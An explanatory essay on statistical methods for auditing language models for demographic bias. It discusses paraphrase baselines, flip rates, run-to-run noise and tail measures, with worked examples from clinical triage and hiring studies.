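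The argument comes from causal inference in epidemiology. A tester can change a patient's described gender to female by changing the pronouns, adding the word "female" or changing the first name. If only gender mattered, all three edits would have the same effect. If their effects differ, each edit is a compound treatment that changes both gender and wording, and "the effect of gender" has no single value. One solution would be to try many versions of the edit and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead estimate how much the wording alone contributes.

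### How the comparison works

The paraphrase has to change about the same share of the text as the gender swap, because larger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased about 5% of the tokens in a set of clinical cases, a small Llama 3.1 model changed its answer to one yes-or-no question in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60% of the tokens. They therefore count the tokens that the swap changes and have another model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original prompt until it has changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, they keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. In one case the swap changed one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" in the description of an ache.

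The next step is to measure how far each edit moves the model's answer. Flip rates are too coarse for this, so Yang and colleagues prefer measures such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the model's probabilities before the edit (P) and after it (Q). If M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum covers all the possible answers. The JSD is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the model moves from certainty about one answer to certainty about another. A fall in the probability of yes from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of 0.021, and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 gives only 0.0003.

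Each prompt now has two divergences, one for the swap and one for its paraphrase. Subtracting the second from the first gives one difference per prompt, and a paired t-test checks whether the average difference is above zero.

Divergences have no sign, so Yang and colleagues use a regression to look for a direction. They set d to +1 if the swap made a man into a woman and −1 if it made a woman into a man, and fit Δ = βd + ε, where Δ is the score of the swapped version minus the score of the paraphrase and ε is random error. With equal numbers of each kind of swap, β is the average effect of making the person female. If any edit made the model slightly more cautious, Δ would shift the same way for both kinds of swap, and the shift would cancel out of β.

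### What the re-tests found

In 2025, Gourabathina and colleagues published MedPerturb, a set of clinical cases, with evidence that gender and writing style influenced models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues re-tested 100 of the cases on two Llama 3.1 models. They used four kinds of edit (swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language), three questions about what care the patient needed and five measures, which made 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language on the smaller model, so none of the gender tests was significant.

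The same cases show why repeating a prompt is not a sufficient control. Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers to every version of each prompt and checked whether an edit changed the answers more than random sampling would. It did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two gender swaps on the larger model. But in 12 of those 14, including both gender swaps, the edit's effect did not stand out from the effects of the paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, so switching the baseline from repeated sampling to paraphrases may not explain all 12.

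DiscrimEval, from a 2023 study by Tamkin and colleagues, contains yes-or-no decisions about people whose age, race and gender vary. Yang and colleagues took 70 scenarios and compared 14 changed profiles with a white man aged 60. None of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase on either model, although some raw effects were large. Changing the man's race to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of yes, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.00 on average, which would take a probability of 50% to 73%.

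This result doesn't rule out a racial bias, because the tests didn't account for the direction of the shifts. All four changes of race moved the larger model towards yes, by between 0.69 and 1.00. If the paraphrases moved it towards yes about as often as towards no, a consistent shift of this size would be good evidence that race has an effect. Yang and colleagues don't report which way the paraphrases moved it on average.

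However, paraphrasing can shift a model's outputs consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues used Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment, to measure how likely an old model, GPT-2 Large, was to refuse treatment, and they kept the sign of each difference. After correction, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, but so were 18 of 28 comparisons between a case and its paraphrase. A signed average therefore needs a paraphrase control too, unless the tester swaps in both directions.

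Yang and colleagues did swap genders in both directions with Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and found a clear bias. They asked two Qwen3 models whether the subject of each of 4,472 biographies was a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a result so strong that it would almost never occur without a real effect. But gender swaps changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so only about 1% of biographies would be close enough to the boundary for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer. An auditor looking for extreme pairs would probably have missed this bias as well.

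### What a comparison of averages can miss

These results suggest that general sensitivity to wording can also produce a long tail of absolute differences. The small model's MedQA figures fit this. Its average JSD was 0.101 for gender swaps and 0.096 for paraphrases, and the p-value of 0.285 implies that the difference between the two had a standard deviation of about 0.27 across questions. With averages of only 0.1, a spread that wide means that most divergences were small and a few were very large. This is probably true of the paraphrases as well as the gender swaps, since their averages and flip rates are so similar.

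A tail of this kind can still harm people. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) reports that hiring models also reacted to résumé edits unrelated to demographics, and suggests that some of their unfairness comes from this general lack of robustness. The applicants still get different results, but the remedy would be to make the model less sensitive to wording in general.

The tests also compare averages, so they can miss a real effect confined to a few prompts. Suppose the patient's gender completely reversed the small model's answer, the largest effect possible, in nine of the 919 MedQA questions and had no effect of its own on the others. This would add about 0.01 to the average difference in JSD, which is little more than one standard error, so the test would usually miss it.

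Flip rates have the same limitation, and *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows why. If a model answers yes with probability p before an edit and q after it, the expected flip rate is the average rate at which each version's answer changes on a re-run, plus (p − q)². A gender swap that moved the probability by 9 points in every case would add 0.8 percentage points to the flip rate, and so would one that moved it by 90 points in one case out of a hundred and had no effect on the rest. The gap between 14.9% and 14.1% on MedQA is also 0.8 points. The formula is for yes-or-no answers, so it applies only loosely to MedQA, but a gap of this size could come from either a slight effect on everyone or a drastic effect on a few.

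Yang and colleagues caution that their null results don't prove there is no effect. Their medical data sets are mostly small, with 100 cases in MedPerturb and 50 in Q-Pain. Their paraphrases may also change the meaning. A doctor could reasonably take a "fairly intense" ache more seriously than a "somewhat intense" one, and if a model does the same, the paraphrase is too strict a baseline for the gender swap. The paraphrases were well matched to the gender edits but usually changed fewer tokens than the long rewrites did, so the five significant results for colourful language may be slightly overstated. The JSD also requires the model's probabilities, which companies such as Anthropic do not provide, and it doesn't suit long written answers. For those, an auditor could compare the word counts or sentiment scores of the responses to swaps and paraphrases.

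### Testing the tail itself

An auditor who cares about the worst cases can compare the tails directly. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) did a version of this in *Bias in the Tails*, using nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés. Four models summarised each résumé twice, at temperature zero, under each of eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. A classifier scored the sentence about the applicant's suitability from 0 to 1 for agency, or how strongly it presents the applicant as someone who takes the initiative.

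The researchers set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences between two runs with the same name, so about 5% of re-runs exceeded it. They then counted how often changing the name produced a difference above the threshold. The last column shows this rate divided by the rate for re-runs, as a range across the eight groups.

| Model | Re-runs with an identical agency score | Tail rate for name swaps ÷ tail rate for re-runs |
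|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6% | 1.01–1.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 55.4% | 1.29–1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 1.39–1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.6% | 1.60–1.77 |

The ratios rise in exactly the same order as the share of identical re-runs, which may partly explain why Gemma seems to be the worst model and GPT-4o mini almost free of the problem. A model that nearly always repeats itself has a very low threshold, so any edit to the prompt could change the output enough to exceed it. In the name pairs with the highest ratios, the average difference in agency was only about 0.05 for Gemma, compared with 0.08 for GPT-4o mini. A paraphrase baseline would show how much of Gemma's ratio comes from the names.

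Nghiem and colleagues argue that the demographic contrast matters more than the form of the names, because swaps within a race produced fewer extreme differences than swaps between races, while name length had no effect. However, all the names within a race shared a surname, so a swap within a race changed only the first name, while a swap between races changed both. The size of the edit could therefore explain some or all of this result. The extreme differences went in both directions about equally often.

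A fuller test would replace the re-runs with matched paraphrases. The auditor would find the disparity that only 5% of paraphrases exceed, then count how many name swaps exceed it. If names have no special effect, about 5% of the swaps should exceed it. This test needs many prompts. With 100 swaps and 100 paraphrases, the expected count is five, but a count of ten would be only weak evidence that names have a special effect. With 2,000 of each, the expected count is 100, and chance alone would seldom produce more than 130.

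When an audit swaps names, replacing a different word may be a better control than paraphrasing. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) describes an audit of a search system that swaps "dedicated" for "committed", Harvard for Stanford, and real names for invented ones. Such controls are imperfect because a university's name may also carry social associations, and an invented name removes the information a familiar one gives.

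### Repeating the extreme pairs

Even if name swaps have the longer tail, the auditor won't know which of the extreme pairs show a real disparity. The auditor can check by running them again, but most will then look less extreme. This is regression to the mean, first described by Francis Galton, and it occurs whenever two measurements of the same thing are not perfectly correlated. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high marks in a midterm test. On average they do less well in the final exam, though they are no less able, because the luck that helped some of them in the midterm doesn't carry over.

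The amount of shrinkage depends on how much of the variation is real. If the true signed differences and the chance errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected result of a second test is the first result multiplied by

r = (variance of the true differences) / (variance of the true differences + variance of the errors).

Suppose a first test finds a 30-point disparity, the true differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10. Then r is 25/125, or 0.2, and the expected second result is 6 points. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the expected second result would be 24 points. When real effects are rare but large, most of the extreme pairs fall close to zero on the retest, while the few that the auditor wants to find stay near 30.

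The retest has to use new outputs, not the ones that made the pair look extreme. Nghiem and colleagues report that 72% to 88% of the résumés with an extreme difference between names also had an extreme difference between re-runs, and conclude that name swaps mostly affect cases that were already unstable. They may be right, but the two measures seem to use the same outputs, so one odd summary would make both differences extreme.

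The retest should also keep the sign of each difference, so that random differences average out. If a single comparison has a chance error of 10 points, the average of 25 fresh comparisons has a standard error of 2, small enough to distinguish a difference of 30 points from one of 6. With 50 pairs to retest, two or three would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level by chance, so the auditor should correct for this or retest the pairs that pass.

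A disparity that persists across repeated samples is not a product of random sampling, but it may still depend on one phrase or one name. The last step is therefore to reword the scenario and try other names from the same two groups. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names per group for this reason. If the disparity disappears with a different Black name, it is still a problem for people with the first name, but it is not evidence of a disparity for Black patients in general.

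Regression to the mean can also make a useless remedy look effective. If a company picks the 20 pairs with the largest disparities, adds an instruction to be fair and retests only those pairs, the disparities will probably fall even if the instruction does nothing. To measure the instruction's effect, the company would also need to retest the same pairs without it.

### Clinical answers that changed with a demographic prefix

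The control matters a great deal for *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026). The study gave six models 150 MedQA questions, once as written and six times with a prefix describing the patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%, the answer with the prefix differed from the answer without it. The paper treats these changes as signals for further review, not automatically as evidence of unfairness.

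The researchers' only control was the single answer without a prefix. They did not test a paraphrase or a neutral prefix, and they ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed if they had asked the same question again. Suppose a model gives one answer nine times out of ten and another answer the rest of the time, whatever the prefix. Two of its answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), which is already close to 20.3%. Using a single baseline also concentrates the changes in certain questions. If the baseline happens to be the rare answer, an average of 5.4 of the six prefixed answers will differ from it, and the question will look like an extreme case of bias.

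When Bellibatlu and colleagues re-ran identical clinical cases on six models, yes-or-no decisions differed between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. These figures can't simply be subtracted from 20.3% because the tasks were different. But Deb Purkayastha and colleagues have records of ten repeated runs per question, and could probably use them to estimate the rate for their own models.

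Adding the prefix changed more than the patient's race or gender. If the software did not detect an age at the start of the question, it set the patient's age to 45. One prompt therefore described a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman comes to the physician". That contradiction could change the answer, whatever the patient's race. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge this and call their method a stress test, not a clean causal experiment.

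The published rates for the six models also don't match the overall rate of 20.3%. They range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%, but each model made 900 comparisons, so their average should equal the overall rate. All six rates correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 150, so they may be percentages of questions rather than comparisons, but the paper doesn't define them that way.

Comparing the six prefixes with each other would be more informative than comparing them with no prefix, because their wording is nearly identical and any contradiction about age applies to all of them. In the example of the 25-year-old woman, the model answered A without a prefix. It kept that answer for the Black man and the Hispanic man, and changed to B for the white man and all three women. That is four changes out of six from the baseline, but among the men only the answer for the white man differs,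 and the answers for the three women are the same. With one answer per prefix, there is too little data to tell whether even the difference among the men would recur.

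## Emergency triage: equal averages and unequal pairs

In emergency triage, a nurse decides how urgently each patient needs care, and some hospitals are piloting language models to help. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether five models assign the same urgency to women and men with the same symptoms. On average they nearly did, with a gap of at most 2.4 percentage points under a standard prompt. Yet in 10% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, the answer changed when the patient's gender and name changed. Whether those changes are bias depends on how often the models would have changed their answers anyway. The study includes a test of this but doesn't use it for that purpose.

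The cases come from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each is a few lines long and includes the patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs and medications. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added first names typical of the patient's gender and race. For 9,346 cases they then wrote a second version with the other gender and a new name from the same racial group. In their example, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, becomes DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same complaint and vital signs.

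The models rated every version on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 5 is for stable patients who will probably need no tests or procedures. Each model ran at temperature zero with four prompts. One was a standard instruction, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, one told the model to ignore demographics, and one, called "blind", left the demographic details out of the case.

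### Three measures of the same pairs

The group difference is the absolute difference between the shares of female and male patients placed at level 1 or 2. Young and Matthews decided in advance that anything below 0.05 was acceptable. Any change of level counts as a flip. They attributed a flip rate below 5% to random variation and took a rate above 15% as a sign of systematic bias. The third measure is the number of flips against women, in which the female version gets the less urgent level, divided by the number of flips against men.

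The table gives the results for the standard prompt. The last column is calculated from the flip rate and the ratio.

| Model | Group difference | Flip rate | Flips against women ÷ flips against men | Net flips against women per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.021 | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.007 | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.024 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
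| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.002 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.004 | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 |

All five models pass the test on group difference but exceed the 5% limit on flips. This can happen because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. The next table shows this for three invented systems, each tested on 100 pairs. Each system rates both versions urgent (level 1 or 2) in 44 pairs and neither version urgent in another 44. The systems differ only in the remaining 12 pairs.

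| System | Only the man is urgent | Only the woman is urgent | Flip rate | Urgent men | Urgent women | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 12% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Q | 8 | 4 | 12% | 52 | 48 | 0.04 |
| R | 12 | 0 | 12% | 56 | 44 | 0.12 |

The flip rate is the sum of the two kinds of flip, and the group difference is the gap between them. If f is the flip rate and R is the ratio of one kind to the other, the group difference is f × |R − 1| / (R + 1). At a flip rate of 12%, the group difference reaches 0.05 only when the ratio exceeds 2.4. System Q would therefore pass, although its flips go against women twice as often as against men. Much the same is true of DeepSeek.

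The formula assumes that every flip crosses the line between levels 2 and 3. A patient who moves from level 3 to level 4 counts as a flip but doesn't change the group difference, so the last column of the first table doesn't exactly match the group differences.

An intervention can also shrink the average difference between groups without reducing the share of pairs that flip. When Young and Matthews told Gemini to ignore demographics, its group difference fell from 0.021 to 0.006 and its ratio from 1.34 to 1.10, but its flip rate stayed at 11.7%. An auditor who looked only at group differences would conclude that the prompt had worked. Under the step-by-step prompt, Gemini barely distinguished between patients and put 93% of cases at level 1. It still looked almost perfectly fair by these measures, with a group difference of 0.002 and a ratio of 1.00.

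The calibration check also did not detect DeepSeek's lean. Young and Matthews tested whether women and men whom a model placed at the same level were admitted to hospital at the same rate. DeepSeek's largest gap was 1.3 percentage points, tied for the smallest of the five models, although it leaned most strongly against women. Young and Matthews correctly conclude that calibration and lean are distinct. But if the check used both versions of each case, as it seems to have done, a small gap was almost guaranteed. The two versions share the same real patient and outcome, and DeepSeek gave both the same level in 88% of pairs, so the women and men at each level would mostly have been the same people.

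### Where the flips go one way

DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 corresponds to about 765 flips against women and 356 against men. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, about 560 would go against women, with a standard deviation of 17, so an imbalance this large is extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

The imbalance is much greater for some complaints than for others. Among DeepSeek's chest-pain cases, 91 flips went against women and 10 against men, a ratio of 9.10. DeepSeek's next highest ratios were 3.88 for neurological complaints and 2.41 for abdominal pain. Gemini's highest ratio was also for chest pain, at 4.83. Young and Matthews had expected psychiatric cases to stand out too, but the ratios were only 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini.

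The ratio of 9.10 is imprecise because only ten flips went against men. Five more would have lowered it to 6.1, and five fewer would have raised it to 18.2. An approximate 95% interval is 5 to 17. The direction is much more certain, because 91 of the 101 flips went the other way, which is about eight standard deviations from an even split. This is convincing even though the chest pain result is the most extreme of 40 combinations of model and complaint.

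Even without the chest-pain cases, DeepSeek's ratio would still be about 1.95, so they don't account for its overall lean. They stand out because almost none of their flips went against men, but they don't seem to flip unusually often. They produced about 9% of DeepSeek's flips, and would make up roughly an eighth of the cases if the sampling achieved its aim of equal numbers in eight categories of complaint. An auditor who ranked complaints by flip rate could easily have overlooked them.

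Disparities in opposite directions can also cancel out across groups of patients. GPT-4.1 Nano's overall ratio of 1.11 looks nearly balanced, but it was 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 44, 1.16 for those aged 45 to 64 and 1.68 for those over 65. So the model tended to disadvantage younger men and older women. Gemini's ratio also rose with age, from 0.91 to 2.13. Young and Matthews point out that this reverses a well-known pattern in human medicine, where the gap between women and men in deaths after a heart attack is widest among younger patients.

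They also describe their results as substantially larger than those of an earlier study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which identical cases received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. That study had a different aim. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes training a language model to imitate the recorded decisions of human staff, so that changes in its output after a gender swap would reveal bias in those decisions. A ratio of 2.15 also can't be compared directly with a difference of 2.1%. If the Bordeaux figure is a difference in percentage points, it should be compared with the net flips in the first table. By that measure, DeepSeek's lean against women is about twice as large, Gemini's is slightly smaller, and the other three models show no comparable lean.

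### The blind prompt as a noise check

The blind prompt was meant to remedy bias. According to the study's appendix, the software deleted the line with the patient's name, age and gender, replaced any remaining gendered pronouns with "they" or "their", and removed other references to age. In the worked example, only the complaint, vital signs, pain level and medications remain, which makes Keisha's and DeShawn's cases identical. The models still rated both versions of every case, so they rated each blind case twice.

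| Model | Flip rate, standard prompt | Flip rate, blind prompt | Ratio, standard prompt | Ratio, blind prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 (0.71–2.20) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 (0.89–1.13) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 (0.84–1.04) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 (0.82–1.18) |

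DeepSeek flipped almost as often between two identical texts as between a woman and a man. The most likely explanation is that most of its flips are run-to-run variation, while its bias against women is a real response to the patient's gender and name. This is an inference from the published figures, and Young and Matthews interpret them differently. They say that all five models are sensitive to gender beyond random variation, and that the blind prompt removed DeepSeek's directional bias but left its flip rate unchanged. In their view, the prompt worked for some models and backfired for Mistral and Nemotron. But if the texts were already identical, no remedy of this kind could have lowered the flip rate further.

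Two results make it less likely that the software left some trace of gender in the blind texts. Gemini received the same texts and flipped in only 0.5% of pairs. The 95% interval for every model's blind ratio also includes 1, as expected if nothing distinguishes the two versions.

In the formula from Bellibatlu and colleagues, an effect adds only its square to the flip rate, so a real bias can leave that rate almost unchanged while greatly changing the ratio of flips against the woman to flips against the man. Suppose a model places a borderline case at level 2 half the time and at level 3 the other half. Two identical copies will differ 50% of the time, with 25% in each direction. Now suppose the model assigns level 2 to the man 60% of the time and to the woman 40% of the time. The flips against her rise to 36% (0.6 × 0.6) and those against him fall to 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The total rises only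 from 50% to 52%, but the ratio rises from 1 to 2.25. If a quarter of all cases were like this and the rest never changed, the overall flip rate would rise only from 12.5% to 13%.

The chest-pain result is strong. By the same arithmetic, for a ratio of 9 in such a borderline case, the model would have to choose level 2 for the man 75% of the time and for the woman only 25%.

The blind texts are an imperfect guide to the noise under the standard prompt, because a model that doesn't know the patient's age may be less certain of its answer. For a better estimate, Young and Matthews tested DeepSeek again, replacing the patient's name with another from the same gender and racial group and keeping everything else, including the age. DeepSeek changed its rating in 9.9% of cases, with a ratio of 1.02. Some of those changes may be reactions to particular names, so the noise is probably no higher than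 9.9%. On this estimate, noise accounts for at most about four fifths of DeepSeek's 12.0%, and the gender swap adds at least two percentage points.

Nemotron's results are much harder to interpret. Two runs that picked at random among three levels would differ 67% of the time, and Nemotron's answers differed between runs on 63.5% of the blind cases. Noise could explain all of its 43.8% flip rate under the standard prompt, and its lean against men is small by comparison. Mistral's flips also look like noise, and noise may account for about half of GPT-4.1 Nano's.

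### Why identical prompts get different answers

All of this happened at a temperature of zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes one reason answers can still differ at that setting. A server often processes one user's prompt in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can slightly change the model's probabilities, which can change the answer when two are nearly tied.

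Repeated runs usually disagree less often than in this study. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a hosted model on clinical cases at a temperature of zero, two runs disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. Three of the four models they ran on their own computer gave the same answer in every run. DeepSeek's 11.9% is high by this standard, and Nemotron's 63.5% is high enough to suggest a fault, such as a server that did not apply the temperature setting. In a later study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews guarded against this kind of problem by setting the routing service to refuse a request if the provider could not apply every setting.

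That study also measured the noise directly. Across 102 combinations of model, type of cue and outcome, changing a patient's race or sex altered the answer a median of only half a percentage point more often than repeating the same question did. The study recommends that audits of clinical AI report the noise floor, and notes that few do.

The triage study directly measured run-to-run variation only for Gemini. Young and Matthews submitted 500 cases twice. Two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%) differed, each by one level, which is very close to the 0.5% under the blind prompt. Gemini's flips are therefore mostly real responses to the changed name and gender, with about 630 against women and 470 against men. Some may be reactions to the change in wording itself, since the study did not test harmless paraphrases. Gemini is still the study's clearest example of nearly equal averages with unequal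 pairs.

Young and Matthews then tested which part of the swap affected Gemini's ratings. Changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of ratings, changing only the name flipped 18.5%, and removing both but keeping the age flipped 18.0%. But changing the name and gender together had flipped only 11.7%. They suggest that a name that matches the patient's gender makes the model's answer more stable, and that Gemini's lean against women comes from the combination of name and gender.

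A difference between servers may be a simpler explanation. The main Gemini test ran on Ollama Cloud and the follow-up tests on OpenRouter. The study compares each follow-up rating with the model's rating of the original case. If the original ratings came from the main test, every comparison also included a change of server, which could have added a similar number of flips to all three. The 0.4% figure doesn't rule this out because both of those runs were on OpenRouter. Such changes can have large effects. In the pain study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, two copies of one Google model, differing in numerical precision and serving software, recommended the high opioid dose at rates about 25 percentage points apart. Sending the unchanged triage cases to both services would show whether this explanation holds for Gemini.

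DeepSeek's follow-up tests all ran on one server, but it is doubtful that age carries the remaining bias, as Young and Matthews infer from them. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 with the name and gender removed and the age kept, compared with 1.00 under the fully blind prompt. The two versions of a case always have the same age, so age alone cannot favour one over the other. The ratios also come from different comparisons. The 1.00 comes from comparing two blind texts, while the 1.25 comes from comparing a text without gender with an original that still had it, so some bias should remain in the second comparison whatever the role of age.

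The same uncertainty affects the other two prompts. The instruction to ignore demographics raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1 Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction drew the models' attention to the patient's demographics. It may instead have made their answers less stable in general, but nobody tested this by running identical texts under that prompt. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek's flip rate to 57.5%. Extra noise is a plausible cause, because *Beyond Reproducibility* reports that random variation affects long answers more than short ones. That prompt also produced the study's only group difference above 0.05, which was 0.075 for DeepSeek.

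### What a flip could mean for a patient

A flip from level 2 to level 3 could mean a dangerous wait, while one from level 4 to level 5 may matter very little. Young and Matthews count both as one flip and don't report, even in the appendices, how many flips covered two or more levels. They give sizes only for the two changes in the repeat test, so the results omit the tail that would matter most to patients.

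Another audit shows that this would take little extra reporting. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added single facts such as race, language or insurance status to children's emergency cases. They published both the share of ratings that changed and the average size of the change. If every change had been one level, the two numbers would be equal. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 16.02% of ratings changed and the mean absolute change was 0.1706 levels. The difference is 0.0104, so at most about 1% of the ratings moved by more than one level. Aljohani and colleagues found that several larger or medically trained models made changes of more than one level more often.

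A large disparity can persist across repeated trials but affect only one group of patients. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) asked three models to advise a patient with a constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, running 30 trials for each combination of age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the 25-year-old man to the emergency room in 96.7% of trials and the 25-year-old woman in 6.7%. It sent patients aged 38 and 65 there every time. The model diagnosed the young woman with a form of raised pressure in the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age, and usually advised an ordinary doctor's appointment. For the young man, it nearly always also mentioned a possible brain mass.

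Wong tested only one set of symptoms and had no clinicians judge which advice was right, but the repeated runs leave little doubt that the difference is real. If one case in a hundred showed this disparity and the rest showed none, the group difference would be only 0.009, well within the limit that Young and Matthews set. The disparity affects young women, whereas Gemini's flips in the triage study went mainly against older women, so a pattern found for one complaint may not hold for another.

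Young and Matthews say they measured disagreement between predictions, not harm to patients. A flip doesn't show which version received the wrong level. If a man's chest pain was rated more urgent than a woman's, his rating may have been too high rather than hers too low. The short written cases also leave out much of what a triage nurse can see, such as how the patient looks, moves and breathes. Because the sample contains far more level 1 patients than a real emergency department, its rates don't predict how many people a deployed system would affect.

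Noise would matter to patients as well. If DeepSeek behaved in use as it did under the blind prompt, about one patient in eight would get a different triage level if the hospital submitted the same case again. This would happen to women and men alike, so an auditor checking for gender bias could reasonably set it aside, but a hospital would need to consider it when deciding whether to use the model.

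## Proposals for measuring the worst disparities

The triage study did not report how large the worst changes were. An auditor can fill this gap by publishing a measure of the tail alongside the mean. Some tail measures need far more data than others, and chance inflates most of them when an audit compares many groups or small groups.

### Five measures of the tail

The table applies five measures to systems X and Z from the first section, which both have a mean disparity of 5 points and a median of 2. In the formulas, d₁ to dₙ are the n disparities in order from smallest to largest.

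| Measure | Formula | System X | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest disparity | dₙ | 30 | 12 |
| 80th percentile | dₖ, where k is 0.8n rounded up | 3 | 10 |
| CVaR of the worst 20% | average of the largest 0.2n disparities | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| Average of the worst three | (dₙ₋₂ + dₙ₋₁ + dₙ) / 3 | 12.7 | 11 |
| Variance | Σ(dᵢ − mean)² / (n − 1) | 78.7 | 21.6 |

Four of the measures rank X as the worse system, but the 80th percentile ranks Z as much worse. The size of the disparities above a percentile doesn't affect it, so the 80th percentile of X would still be 3 if the disparity of 30 were 300. When there are few disparities, a percentile can also vary with the rule the software uses to calculate it. Common rules give 5, 7.5 or 17.5 for the 90th percentile of X.

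CVaR uses the values beyond the cutoff. If the largest disparity in X were 300 instead of 30, the CVaR of the worst 20% would rise from 17.5 to 152.5. The auditor chooses how much of the tail to include. For X, the CVaR of the worst 10% is the largest disparity, 30, and the CVaR of the worst 100% is the mean, 5.

### Chance differences between many groups

Auditors also use these measures to compare groups, for example by subtracting the lowest approval rate among twenty nationalities from the highest. The result is nearly always above zero, even if the system treats every group alike, because each rate comes from a limited number of people.

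Suppose the true approval rate is 50% in every group and the audit includes 100 people from each. Each observed rate has a standard error of 5 points. With two groups, the expected gap between them is about 6 points. With twenty groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates is about 19 points, and 5% of audits would find a gap of more than 25 points. An auditor who compared the gap between two sexes with the gap between the highest and lowest of twenty nationalities would probably conclude that nationality mattered more, even though neither affected approval. With 1,000 people in each of the twenty groups, the expected gap would fall to about 6 points.

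One small group can cause the same problem. The measured rate for a group of 25 people has a standard error of 10 points, so such a group will often have the highest or lowest rate simply because it is small.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries of the differences between groups, including the largest gap and the variance. They proved that three overstate the true differences on average, and found that all six did so in simulations of 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups.

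For the variance, the size of the error has a simple formula. If K groups have observed rates with standard errors σ₁ to σ_K, then

expected observed variance = true variance + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / K.

The correction subtracts an estimate of the last term and sets any negative result to zero. In the example of twenty identical groups, the expected observed variance is 25 squared points, all of it from chance, and the correction subtracts 25. The statistician William Cochran introduced the correction in 1954 for a different purpose.

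Calculating a margin of error requires a further correction. Analysts often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws people at random from the audit's own data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Each draw adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the data. For a group of n people with a rate of p, Lum and colleagues therefore subtract 2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n², almost twice the original correction.

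They simulated 100 groups of about 50 people with no true differences between the groups, and calculated 95% intervals in each of 1,000 trials. None of the intervals contained the true variance of zero without the second correction, but more than 99% did with it. When the groups really differed, the intervals contained the true variance in 93% to 95% of trials with both corrections, compared with 60% to 68% with only the first.

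They also tested a model that uses 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without correction, the share of high earners that the model correctly identified seemed to vary between age groups and between racial groups. The doubly corrected intervals included zero, so chance could explain the variation. The model may still treat the groups unequally. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, so the audit could have missed even a large disparity there.

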